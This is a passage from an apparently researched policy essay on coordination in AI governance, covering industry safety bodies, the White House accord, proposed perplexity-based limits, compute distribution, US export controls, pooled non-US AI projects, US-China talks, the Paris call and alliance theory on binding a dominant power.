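| Frontier Model Forum | Founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Neither xAI nor Nvidia was among these six | To exchange information voluntarily | None announced |
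| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first | To set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | The companies themselves | Nothing | None |
| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI | Microsoft and Amazon | To set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |

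The Frontier Model Forum's founders described it in *Our purpose* as a vehicle for discussion and action on AI safety across organisations. This modest aim suits a group that mainly shares information.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a Standards Authority to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He expected the industry to provide most of the money, as well as the compute for large-scale tests. A company that supplied much of that compute would gain influence over the body testing its systems.

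The three companies wanted the government to oversee the Authority, but a draft executive order stalled. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

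The Authority was still a plan in late September 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The working group was still discussing possible leaders and had not yet approached everyone on its list. It had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist was still calling on the industry to create shared limits, so the Authority had evidently not agreed on any by then.

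The plan lacks the legal backing that FINRA has. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. An AI developer expelled from a private association could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. The Authority would have much more power over companies that needed its certificate than over a dominant developer whose customers had few alternatives.

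The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists senior signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

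They disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, hoped the labs would design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies worry about competition, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

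The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the wider corporate membership of the two newer arrangements. Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed new government oversight. They were probably willing to sign partly because the accord can force them to do so little.

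On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026 they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce a process for controls that would stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 they committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

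Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor or held a meeting. They will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor had the access and independence to find problems, especially since the company chooses and pays the auditor. The minimum standards are also internal, so two companies could both meet the deadline with very different controls.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their absence matters little for rules about how developers test models, but it would matter more for an agreement to limit compute, because if a member gave up chips, a cloud company could rent them to a developer outside the agreement.

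### A common limit and its unequal effects

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to "common limits" that they would not cross until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour better. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, and that its models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

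A limit of this kind affects the leader first. Suppose one developer has reached 0.76 and another 0.80, on a scale where lower is more capable, and both agree to stop at 0.70. The leader loses its lead because the follower can keep going until it also reaches 0.70, and the follower gives up nothing until then. If both agreed instead to use a fifth less compute, their shares of compute would stay the same. Followers should therefore prefer a common ceiling, and the leader should prefer proportional cuts. OpenAI's support for a ceiling is some evidence that it is sincere, unless it expects competitors to reach the ceiling first.

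Competitors might do so because of how the limit is measured. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has an average error per token of 0.90, while the one that divides it into 130 has an average of 0.69, already below a limit of 0.70.

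OpenAI employees replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that the measure was easy to adjust. It can be adjusted, for example by dividing the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. But OpenAI's published figures come from data in its own internal code, and rivals would need a shared test that no company could prepare for.

Pachocki acknowledged other weaknesses, including that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without its perplexity falling. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that a limit on trained models would let companies keep improving their methods during the pause, so progress could suddenly resume if the pause ended. He preferred limits on compute.

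OpenAI published its own measurements with the proposal. Pachocki accepted that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. In the race model, a follower that knows it is close may take more risks, so the concern may be more than commercial. Neither OpenAI's post nor the early reporting on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that discussing perplexity could help fulfil the White House accord, but the accord's other signatories had not promised to stop at any level of capability.

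### Antitrust law

According to Infocom, lawyers have warned that coordination among the large labs could count as a restriction of output and so break American competition law. Amodei suggested the government consider exempting cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought no exemption was necessary.

They may have been thinking of different agreements. Lehane was discussing OpenAI's existing work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but gave no details. Exchanging warnings and developing tests probably need no exemption, but a promise not to train larger models has less legal protection. A court might still accept the promise if it made customers safer, but relying on that untested argument would be a serious risk for companies.

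Competition law also makes it harder to compensate for inequality between companies. The race and restraint examples both relied on payments between unequal members, but between competing companies such payments could look like paying a rival not to compete. Developers might compensate each other less directly, for example with access to compute for safety research, but this would make the follower more dependent on the leader. An exemption that allowed joint limits but forbade payments might therefore produce agreements that only equally placed companies wanted to join.

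### Rules written by the largest companies

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs safeguards but objected to the largest companies choosing them. 李 reports similar worries that the Standards Authority could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

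Gomez's argument holds even if the companies are sincere. Engineers at a large lab may write a rule that seems reasonable to them because they already have the staff and compute to follow it. The same rule could be expensive for a smaller rival, even though nobody meant to exclude it. Open-model developers also cannot withdraw a model from everyone who has downloaded it, so a standard that requires this would rule out their whole approach.

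The companies' main reply is that serious risks come from the most capable models, so the strictest rules should apply to those. The Authority plans to set benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, and a small developer whose model falls below them might face no new costs. This partly answers the objection, but the three founders would strongly influence the benchmarks, and a company would cross the threshold just as its model became good enough to compete with theirs.

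OpenAI has also supported efforts that it would not control. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it backs the Appia Foundation, which is to develop open specifications for outside assessors to use. It reportedly supports two bipartisan proposals in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require labs to submit new models to independent evaluators, and the other proposal would let the Commerce Secretary require safety tests before release. Either would move some decisions away from the companies, though a company that supports a law can still lobby over its details.

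Neither proposal had become law by late November, and *United States*, by Tam, notes that this was true of the federal bills in general. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, whether or not they belong to an industry group. For smaller companies, who sets the threshold may matter more than whether the rules are voluntary. Cohere would gain little from a standard being voluntary if its largest customers bought only from companies that met it.

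## Groups of governments in which one holds most compute

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners declared they would work together to protect AI supply chains. The next day the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for many advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had signed the declaration. Few governments can do much about such decisions, because most of the world's AI compute is in American data centres or belongs to American companies.

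### Location, ownership and control

An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts as Emirati by location and American by ownership. It isn't always clear whether published national shares of compute are based on location or ownership.

| What the figure counts | Date | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI clusters | 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Under 5% (EU) |
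| Ownership | Around the end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | About 11%, measured by power | – |
| "Control" by companies | October 2025 | Nearly 75% | 15% | 5% |

The American and Chinese figures for location come from Epoch AI. The European figure comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes China's 11% from Epoch's data on chip owners. Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work, so China's share of actual computing power is probably lower.

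The last row comes from *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The figures in that row are so close to those for location that they may measure the same thing. Chinese companies also rent chips in Southeast Asia, and these would not be counted as China's under either location or ownership.

None of these figures measures control, meaning the ability to stop someone else's computing. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The cluster will be Japanese by location and ownership, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that it will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. All of the percentages therefore understate American control over compute.

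### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the minerals, chips and data centres that AI needs. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined in June after initial French opposition.

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories describe the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, and they resolve to set up working groups. They don't promise anyone chips or set a penalty for a member that fails to protect those technologies and infrastructure. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, although ASML is Dutch and Taiwan's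 TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

The partners supply things that the United States can't quickly replace by spending more. Japan and South Korea provide memory chips, wafers and production equipment. Australia has large deposits of lithium and rare earths. The UAE offers capital, electricity and land. The National reports that Abu Dhabi is to host a joint campus with 5 gigawatts of power.

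Minerals are probably the most urgent need. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share at around 60% of mining, 90% of processing and 94% of permanent magnets. New mines and refineries take years to build, so the partners can't offset Chinese leverage soon.

China objects to the whole approach. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an exclusive "small circle". But China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica.

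The US State Department drafted a letter that, according to Brookings, treats Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica's. The letter does not name China, so it could also apply to a project run by Europe and Japan. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it. If it did, the United States, the strongest member, would be trying to limit the other members' alternatives to the group, which would make its own threats more effective.

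### What partners can lose

The November chip rule took effect four days after the declaration and placed restrictions on three of the nine partners that had signed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Singapore needs licences except for certain US-related recipients, and the UAE needs them except for transactions involving only preapproved organisations. Israeli companies that design advanced chips can't qualify as "authorized", which could disrupt their production unless they already have another form of approval.

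The rule mainly targeted China. US export controls had covered shipments of chips, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best ones rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes. The rule also scrapped a worldwide licensing plan that the Biden administration had adopted but the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. Partners such as Japan and Britain therefore had less reason to complain than Singapore.

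How quickly the United States can cut a partner off depends on what the partner is using. It can end online access to a model within hours. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. A partner could lose rented compute nearly as fast if Washington ordered the cloud company to stop providing it.

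A partner that owns its chips can usually keep running them, but it may not be able to replace them. Companies replace AI chips every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the world's compute tripled in a year and a country with 5% of it could buy no new chips, its share would fall to about 1.7%.

### Carnegie's compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to combine their sites, electricity, capital and positions in the supply chain. They argue that speed makes a site valuable. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less, about $441 million.

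| Country | Estimated time from project approval to running chips |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

Most partners currently have little to offer the United States as hosts, because it builds faster than they do. But American projects face local opposition and crowded electricity grids, and a one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Sites abroad therefore give it some protection against delays at home.

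The UAE is a difficult case for a coalition of democracies because it ranks first in the model but is a monarchy. It is also close to a war, and in a scenario where the conflict with Iran drags on, it falls to sixth, with returns 7.8% below those in the United States.

Under the proposal, partners would get faster approval for each other's investments, joint research on safety and security, and common rules for reporting incidents. They would also have data centres on their territory, which gives them some leverage because a host government can cut off the power. American data centres may make a host safer, much as American bases do in Japan, because the United States would lose something if an enemy attacked the host. But data centres can also attract attacks. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the UAE.

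### Projects without the United States or China

In November 2025 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They warned that countries without advanced models or the hardware to train them would have to choose between dependence and weakness, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

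The OECD.AI post makes a similar case. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training has a large fixed cost, which countries can share and then each run the model for their own citizens. The post also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of them already work for American companies, so a new project would have to persuade them to leave.

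The compute is harder to find than the people. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. According to the post, five European "gigafactories" would each provide over 100,000 chips by 2027, but Brookings reports that the EU opened the tender only in July 2026 and that the first sites won't operate until about mid-2028.

If all five open and use chips that each do the work of 2.5 H100s, roughly the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Europe could put that 1.25 million into one project only by giving it all five, but their backers expect them to serve many users.

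In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that competing at the frontier would take about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and 5–6 GW of power, at a total cost of roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Winning political support, for example through electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
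| Renting compute at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

The chips would provide about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated worldwide in May 2026. Leicht argues that the project would need less compute than an American developer because it wouldn't have to serve so many customers.

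Even allowing for that, four years is a long time. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research. If that half grew fourfold a year, it would pass Leicht's total around mid-2027. Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI expects that once the leading labs use a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more on how fast the industry can make chips. A pooled project is much more likely to catch up if growth slows soon.

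Some supporters of pooling hope to need less compute. The OECD.AI post cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral as companies that came close to the leaders while spending less. Leicht replies that the well-known low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments and the compute that a lab's own coding agents use. This is a good reason to distrust the figures, though it doesn't rule out a more efficient method.

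Brookings recommends focusing instead on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, starting with a small group of governments and companies around Noetra. It estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions. But EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to the project's products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender.

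Leicht considers most cheaper plans pointless. He argues that foreigners should buy the best American models if they still can, and that if Washington withholds those models, a model that is some way behind won't protect anyone. This is convincing for cyberwarfare, where a second-best model may be worth very little, but much less so for a hospital or a railway, which mainly needs a system that keeps working when foreign access ends. Leicht accepts that weaker models are useful where frontier capability doesn't matter. He also thinks his own plan is very unlikely to happen, and presents it partly to show how much real independence would cost.

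### Buying off the members

A project outside American control would give the US government a reason to tempt members away. Leicht expects the US government to offer data centres and exemptions from export controls, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. American companies could also make generous offers. The Abu Dhabi campus alone is planned to have about as much power as Leicht's entire project.

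Suppose five members share a cost of $500 billion equally, and each values the finished model at $150 billion.

| Members remaining | Each pays ($ billion) | Each nets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 125 | 25 |
| 3 | 167 | −17 |

An American offer worth slightly more than $50 billion would win over the first member. The second would then leave for slightly more than $25 billion, because the first departure would have raised its share of the bill. The other three would then give up the project. Offers worth about $75 billion in total would end a project worth $250 billion to its members.

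Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their resources irrevocably in advance. If a member has already paid $60 billion, finishing the project costs it only another $40 billion and still brings it $150 billion. The United States would then have to offer it more than $110 billion to leave. But this protects the project only after the members have paid, so Washington would do best to make its offers early.

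The United States would also have less reason to honour an offer of future access once the project had collapsed. If a member saw only a 60% chance that Washington would honour an offer worth $80 billion, it would value the offer at $48 billion and stay. Episodes like the June suspension could therefore help hold such a group together by making members doubt Washington's offers.

Brookings would tie each member's access to its contributions and require a supermajority for major spending decisions, so that no single member could block them. Tying access to contributions works well for shared compute, because the others can cut off a member that stops contributing. It works less well for a finished model. If each country runs its own copy, as the OECD.AI post suggests, a member could leave and keep using it. The others could refuse to give it the next version, but that is a serious threat only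 while models are improving quickly.

The members would also need American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would restrict supplies such as ASML's machines if Washington blocked chip sales to the project. He hopes this would lead Nvidia to lobby on their behalf, but calls it a highly risky bet. Brookings advises against using such supplies as leverage because it would invite a confrontation. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the project, since the chips it wants to buy depend on the same machines.

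### Agreements between the United States and China

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. In mid-November their emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

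The US and Chinese governments described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim. Neither account describes a limit on developing AI or a way to check compliance.

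The United States hosts about five times as much compute as China, but the two are much closer to equal in how badly they can hurt each other, because the United States can restrict chips and China can restrict minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

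This kind of equality can make promises more reliable. In the repeated game, the stronger member needed a δ of at least 0.67 to keep its promise, because it still got 8 per period after cooperation ended. If its rival could retaliate hard enough to reduce that payoff to 2, the stronger member would need a δ of only 0.33.

But a close race also makes cheating more tempting, because a small advantage may decide who wins. If cheating once brought 26 instead of 14, the threshold would go back up to 16/24, or 0.67. Mutual leverage therefore helps most with agreements where cheating gains little, such as one to warn each other about accidents, and less with a promise to stop improving AI.

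The United States and China would probably also disagree about the form of any limit, for the same reason that unequal companies would. Proportional cuts would preserve America's lead, while a common ceiling at China's level would erase it without requiring China to cut anything.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation concerned that AI could cause human extinction, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would limit the compute anyone could use to train a model. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. Both have enough compute to train models up to a low limit, so America's surplus would no longer help it train stronger models, though the country could still run more copies of existing ones.

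An agreement between the United States and China would cover far more of the problem for AI than it would for climate. About 90% of the compute in known clusters is located in these two countries, so the rest of the world couldn't immediately replace what they gave up. Other countries could catch up later if they were free to buy the chips that the two leaders no longer used. China would also have to trust the United States, which is restricting its access to chips. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that these restrictions would continue (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

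### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, mostly by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed the resulting declaration. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

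The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. The list may include governments that only took part in the meeting.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, which leaves them a lot of discretion. All signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents. They set no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak.

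The six governments probably host only a few per cent of the world's AI compute. But the companies that signed include OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used nearly half the compute of the five large American developers at the end of 2025. Microsoft, which owns much of the compute that others rent, signed too. If the companies keep their promises, the call will cover much more compute than the six countries host.

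The American and Chinese governments can benefit from the call without signing it. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and to create a public repository of testing tools, which outsiders can use for free. They could encourage others to join by sharing confidential warnings only with members, but this would be a mistake if an urgent warning then failed to reach Google or the US government.

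Google and Meta had signed the White House accord less than two months earlier, so they don't reject all voluntary promises. Their absence from the Paris call more likely reflects its terms or its sponsors, though neither explanation is certain. The others also went ahead without the US government, so its participation wasn't essential. Turning these promises into binding limits would be much harder without it, because the US, unlike France, has legal authority over most of the leading developers. BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

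### How far compute resembles military protection

Access to compute is much easier to withhold than military protection. The United States can refuse chips to Singapore without exposing American territory to attack, whereas abandoning a country on an enemy's route may endanger the next one. Chips are also scarce, so those that go to one partner aren't available to another, while nuclear deterrence can cover an extra ally without taking much protection from the others.

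Excluded countries can still download open Chinese models, some of which Brookings describes as near the frontier. These models may be good enough for most companies, which reduces how much a government should give up for American access. Excluded countries would also share in any protection from an AI disaster, because the United States can't limit it to its partners.

The Europe 2031 forecast assumes that China's share of compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. A shift that slow needn't destroy an agreement, because the member losing ground can usually get acceptable terms at each step. An agreement is at greater risk if better AI speeds up the research behind the next model, because a small lead in compute could then become a large lead in capability before the other side could respond.

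A partner that loses access to American models can't quickly build a substitute. Even in the fastest countries, a typical data centre takes 22 months or more to build, not counting the time needed to develop a model. Anthropic's foreign customers had almost no warning before the June suspension, whereas NATO members had months of warning that American troops might leave.

Cheating is much harder to detect in an agreement about chips than in a military alliance. It is usually obvious whether an ally has sent its army to war, even if people disagree about what the treaty required, but it is hard to know who is using a chip. The November rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure in US export law. That is about 760 H100s, a tiny part of a large data centre. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, bought more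 than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years for data centres in Malaysia, and denies diverting any to China.

The strongest member's own broken promises are easier to see. If it withholds models or chips, its partners notice immediately, but they can do little to punish it.

The US rule resembles the trade Morrow described, in which a state receives protection in exchange for deference. When Singapore or one of the other four countries under the same licensing requirement applies for a licence, US officials will consider how effective its export controls are and how well it coordinates enforcement with Washington, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government can therefore improve its access to compute by following American policy towards China.

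But deference is worth less if Washington may cut off a loyal partner anyway. Suppose access is worth $10 billion a year, and following American policy raises a partner's chance of keeping it from 60% to 90%. The partner should accept costs of up to $3 billion a year. If domestic American politics might end everyone's access, so that a loyal partner's chance is only 70%, it should accept no more than $1 billion a year. The June suspension had this effect because Anthropic's foreign customers lost access no matter how helpful their governments had been.

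A protector can also defend an ally without giving it an army, whereas a country that buys chips acquires part of the capability itself. If it buys enough, it may need its supplier less, so selling chips can reduce American influence. The United States can limit this by having American companies run the data centres abroad. The November rule encourages this by exempting American-owned recipients in Singapore and the other four countries from the licensing requirement if they meet its reporting rules.

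## Arrangements that bind the strongest member

The United States limits what its partners can do with its chips by encouraging them to leave their data centres under American control. A strong state can also accept limits on itself, as the United States did after 1945. Few countries could have stopped it from acting alone, but it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions for international finance.

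### The case for self-restraint

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks why a state at the height of its power would accept limits on that power. In his account, a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its advantage into an order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it won't dominate or abandon them later. Joint institutions help because they restrict how and when it can use its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to rules that suit the strong one.

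Ikenberry compares arrangements that bind the strongest member to a constitution, which "limits the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner can't use its victory to exclude the loser from power permanently.

Suppose a strong state could extract 10 from the others this year by dominating them, but its strength is fading, so the amount will fall by 1 every year. Under agreed rules it would get 7 every year. Over ten years, the state would get 55 by dominating the others and 70 under the rules. By accepting the rules, it gives up 6 over the first three years and gains 21 over the last six.

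It would get even more, 76, by dominating for three years and then proposing the rules, but only if the others would still accept the same terms. Ikenberry argues that a wide gap in power helps the leading state lock in a favourable order and gives weaker states more reason to want protection from that state. A leader that waits as its lead shrinks may therefore get a worse deal. But weaker states can also see that the leader is declining, and Ikenberry acknowledges that they might prefer to wait.

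He also expects democracies to bind themselves more easily, and credits the institutions of 1945 with keeping relations among the industrial democracies stable after the Soviet threat ended.

### Can a strong state discard the limits?

In the first year of the example, the strong state would gain 3 by ignoring the rules. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions could stop a strong state from doing this. He argued that an institution independent of strong states has no means of binding them, while one they control binds only the weak. He thought America's allies had stayed because they trusted American intentions.

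In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), Robert Jervis agreed that an institution can't stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. But he thought institutions could affect what a state wants, and what it is able to do, long before it makes that decision. For example, NATO met many of Germany's needs for security and status during the Cold War, which is partly why a German leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons today would have none.

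This answer works well for Germany but less well for the United States. Jervis conceded that American power and geographical insulation let the United States resist much of this influence, which was partly why he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

Schweller proposed a test of whether institutions change what states want. If institutions do, members should follow the rules more consistently over time, even as the leading state declines. If members follow the rules less as it declines, its power was probably the main reason they complied. The test is difficult to apply because scholars disagree about when a leading state is in decline.

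Ikenberry (2019) reconsiders his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* in light of later events, including the Iraq War. The United States invaded in 2003 without UN Security Council approval and over French and German objections. Institutions didn't stop the invasion, but NATO survived. The American threats over Greenland are harder to reconcile with Ikenberry's account, because Denmark belonged to the most developed of the institutions meant to reassure weaker states.

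### What weaker allies get in writing

A weak state that doubts its protector could ask for a stricter treaty. Mattes, in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), studied when states get one, using two-member alliances from 1919 to 2001. She looked at three kinds of provision that make a promise more reliable:

- Precise wording about when the obligation applies leaves less room for excuses.
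- Linking the alliance to another issue, such as trade, means that a state which breaks one promise puts the other at risk.
- Joint institutions, such as a shared command, make allies plan and work together in peacetime.

All three safeguards are burdensome, so Mattes expected states to want them mainly when a prospective partner had broken alliance promises before. She expected such a record to lead to safeguards mostly between states of similar strength, since each relies on the other and can insist on them. In an unequal alliance, the minor power wants safeguards but has too little bargaining power to get them, and the major power may see no need for them. Her results generally supported these expectations.

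The Philippines' long wait for a plain American answer about the South China Sea fits this pattern.

Turney found that in two-member alliances from 1815 to 2003, unequal partners created joint institutions more often than equal partners did, and that those institutions were deeper. This seems to contradict Mattes's finding, but both can be true. Mattes asked whether a record of broken promises leads to stricter treaties, while Turney asked how much institutional structure alliances contain, for whatever reason. A strong state may want a joint command or a permanent base to extend its influence, even if it doesn't want to reassure its ally.

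Some joint institutions in unequal alliances restrict the weaker side. Wig (2011), in *The Correlates of Subordination*, examined alliances whose design lets the stronger state limit its ally's autonomy. These alliances were associated with large differences in size and power, former colonial ties and the stronger state's fear of being dragged into a war. The number of joint institutions in an unequal alliance is therefore a poor measure of how tightly the alliance binds its strongest member.

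Leppo, in *Abandonment and Entrapment Within Military Alliances*, found that institutionalisation in defence pacts after the Second World War did not rise or fall steadily with the partner's reliability.

### Capping what the strongest member pays

International organisations often don't tie a member's voting power to what it pays. The UN General Assembly divides the regular budget mainly according to national income, with reductions for poorer countries and a ceiling on any one member's share. The United States pays the maximum share but has one vote in the Assembly, the same as Tuvalu. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, contributions also follow national income, and each member state has one vote in the governing council.

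A ceiling on contributions saves the largest member money, but it also makes the other members less dependent on that member. In the table, four members share a budget of 100 in proportion to their income, and a ceiling then limits the largest member's contribution to 40.

| Member | Pays without a ceiling | Pays with a ceiling of 40 | Pays if the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60 | 40 | – |
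| Second | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Third | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Fourth | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The ceiling raises the smaller members' bills by half. But if the largest member leaves, their bills rise by about two-thirds from that higher level, compared with 150% if there had been no ceiling. The smaller members therefore have less to fear from the largest member's threat to leave.

This explains why people with opposite aims have supported a lower ceiling on the largest contributor's share of the UN budget. The US Congress wanted to save money, while Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, argued in 1985 for spreading the cost more evenly so that the UN would depend less on that contributor.

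A ceiling doesn't ensure that the largest member pays even its reduced share. Under the UN Charter, a country that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. This is a mild punishment for the United States, which would keep its veto in the Security Council.

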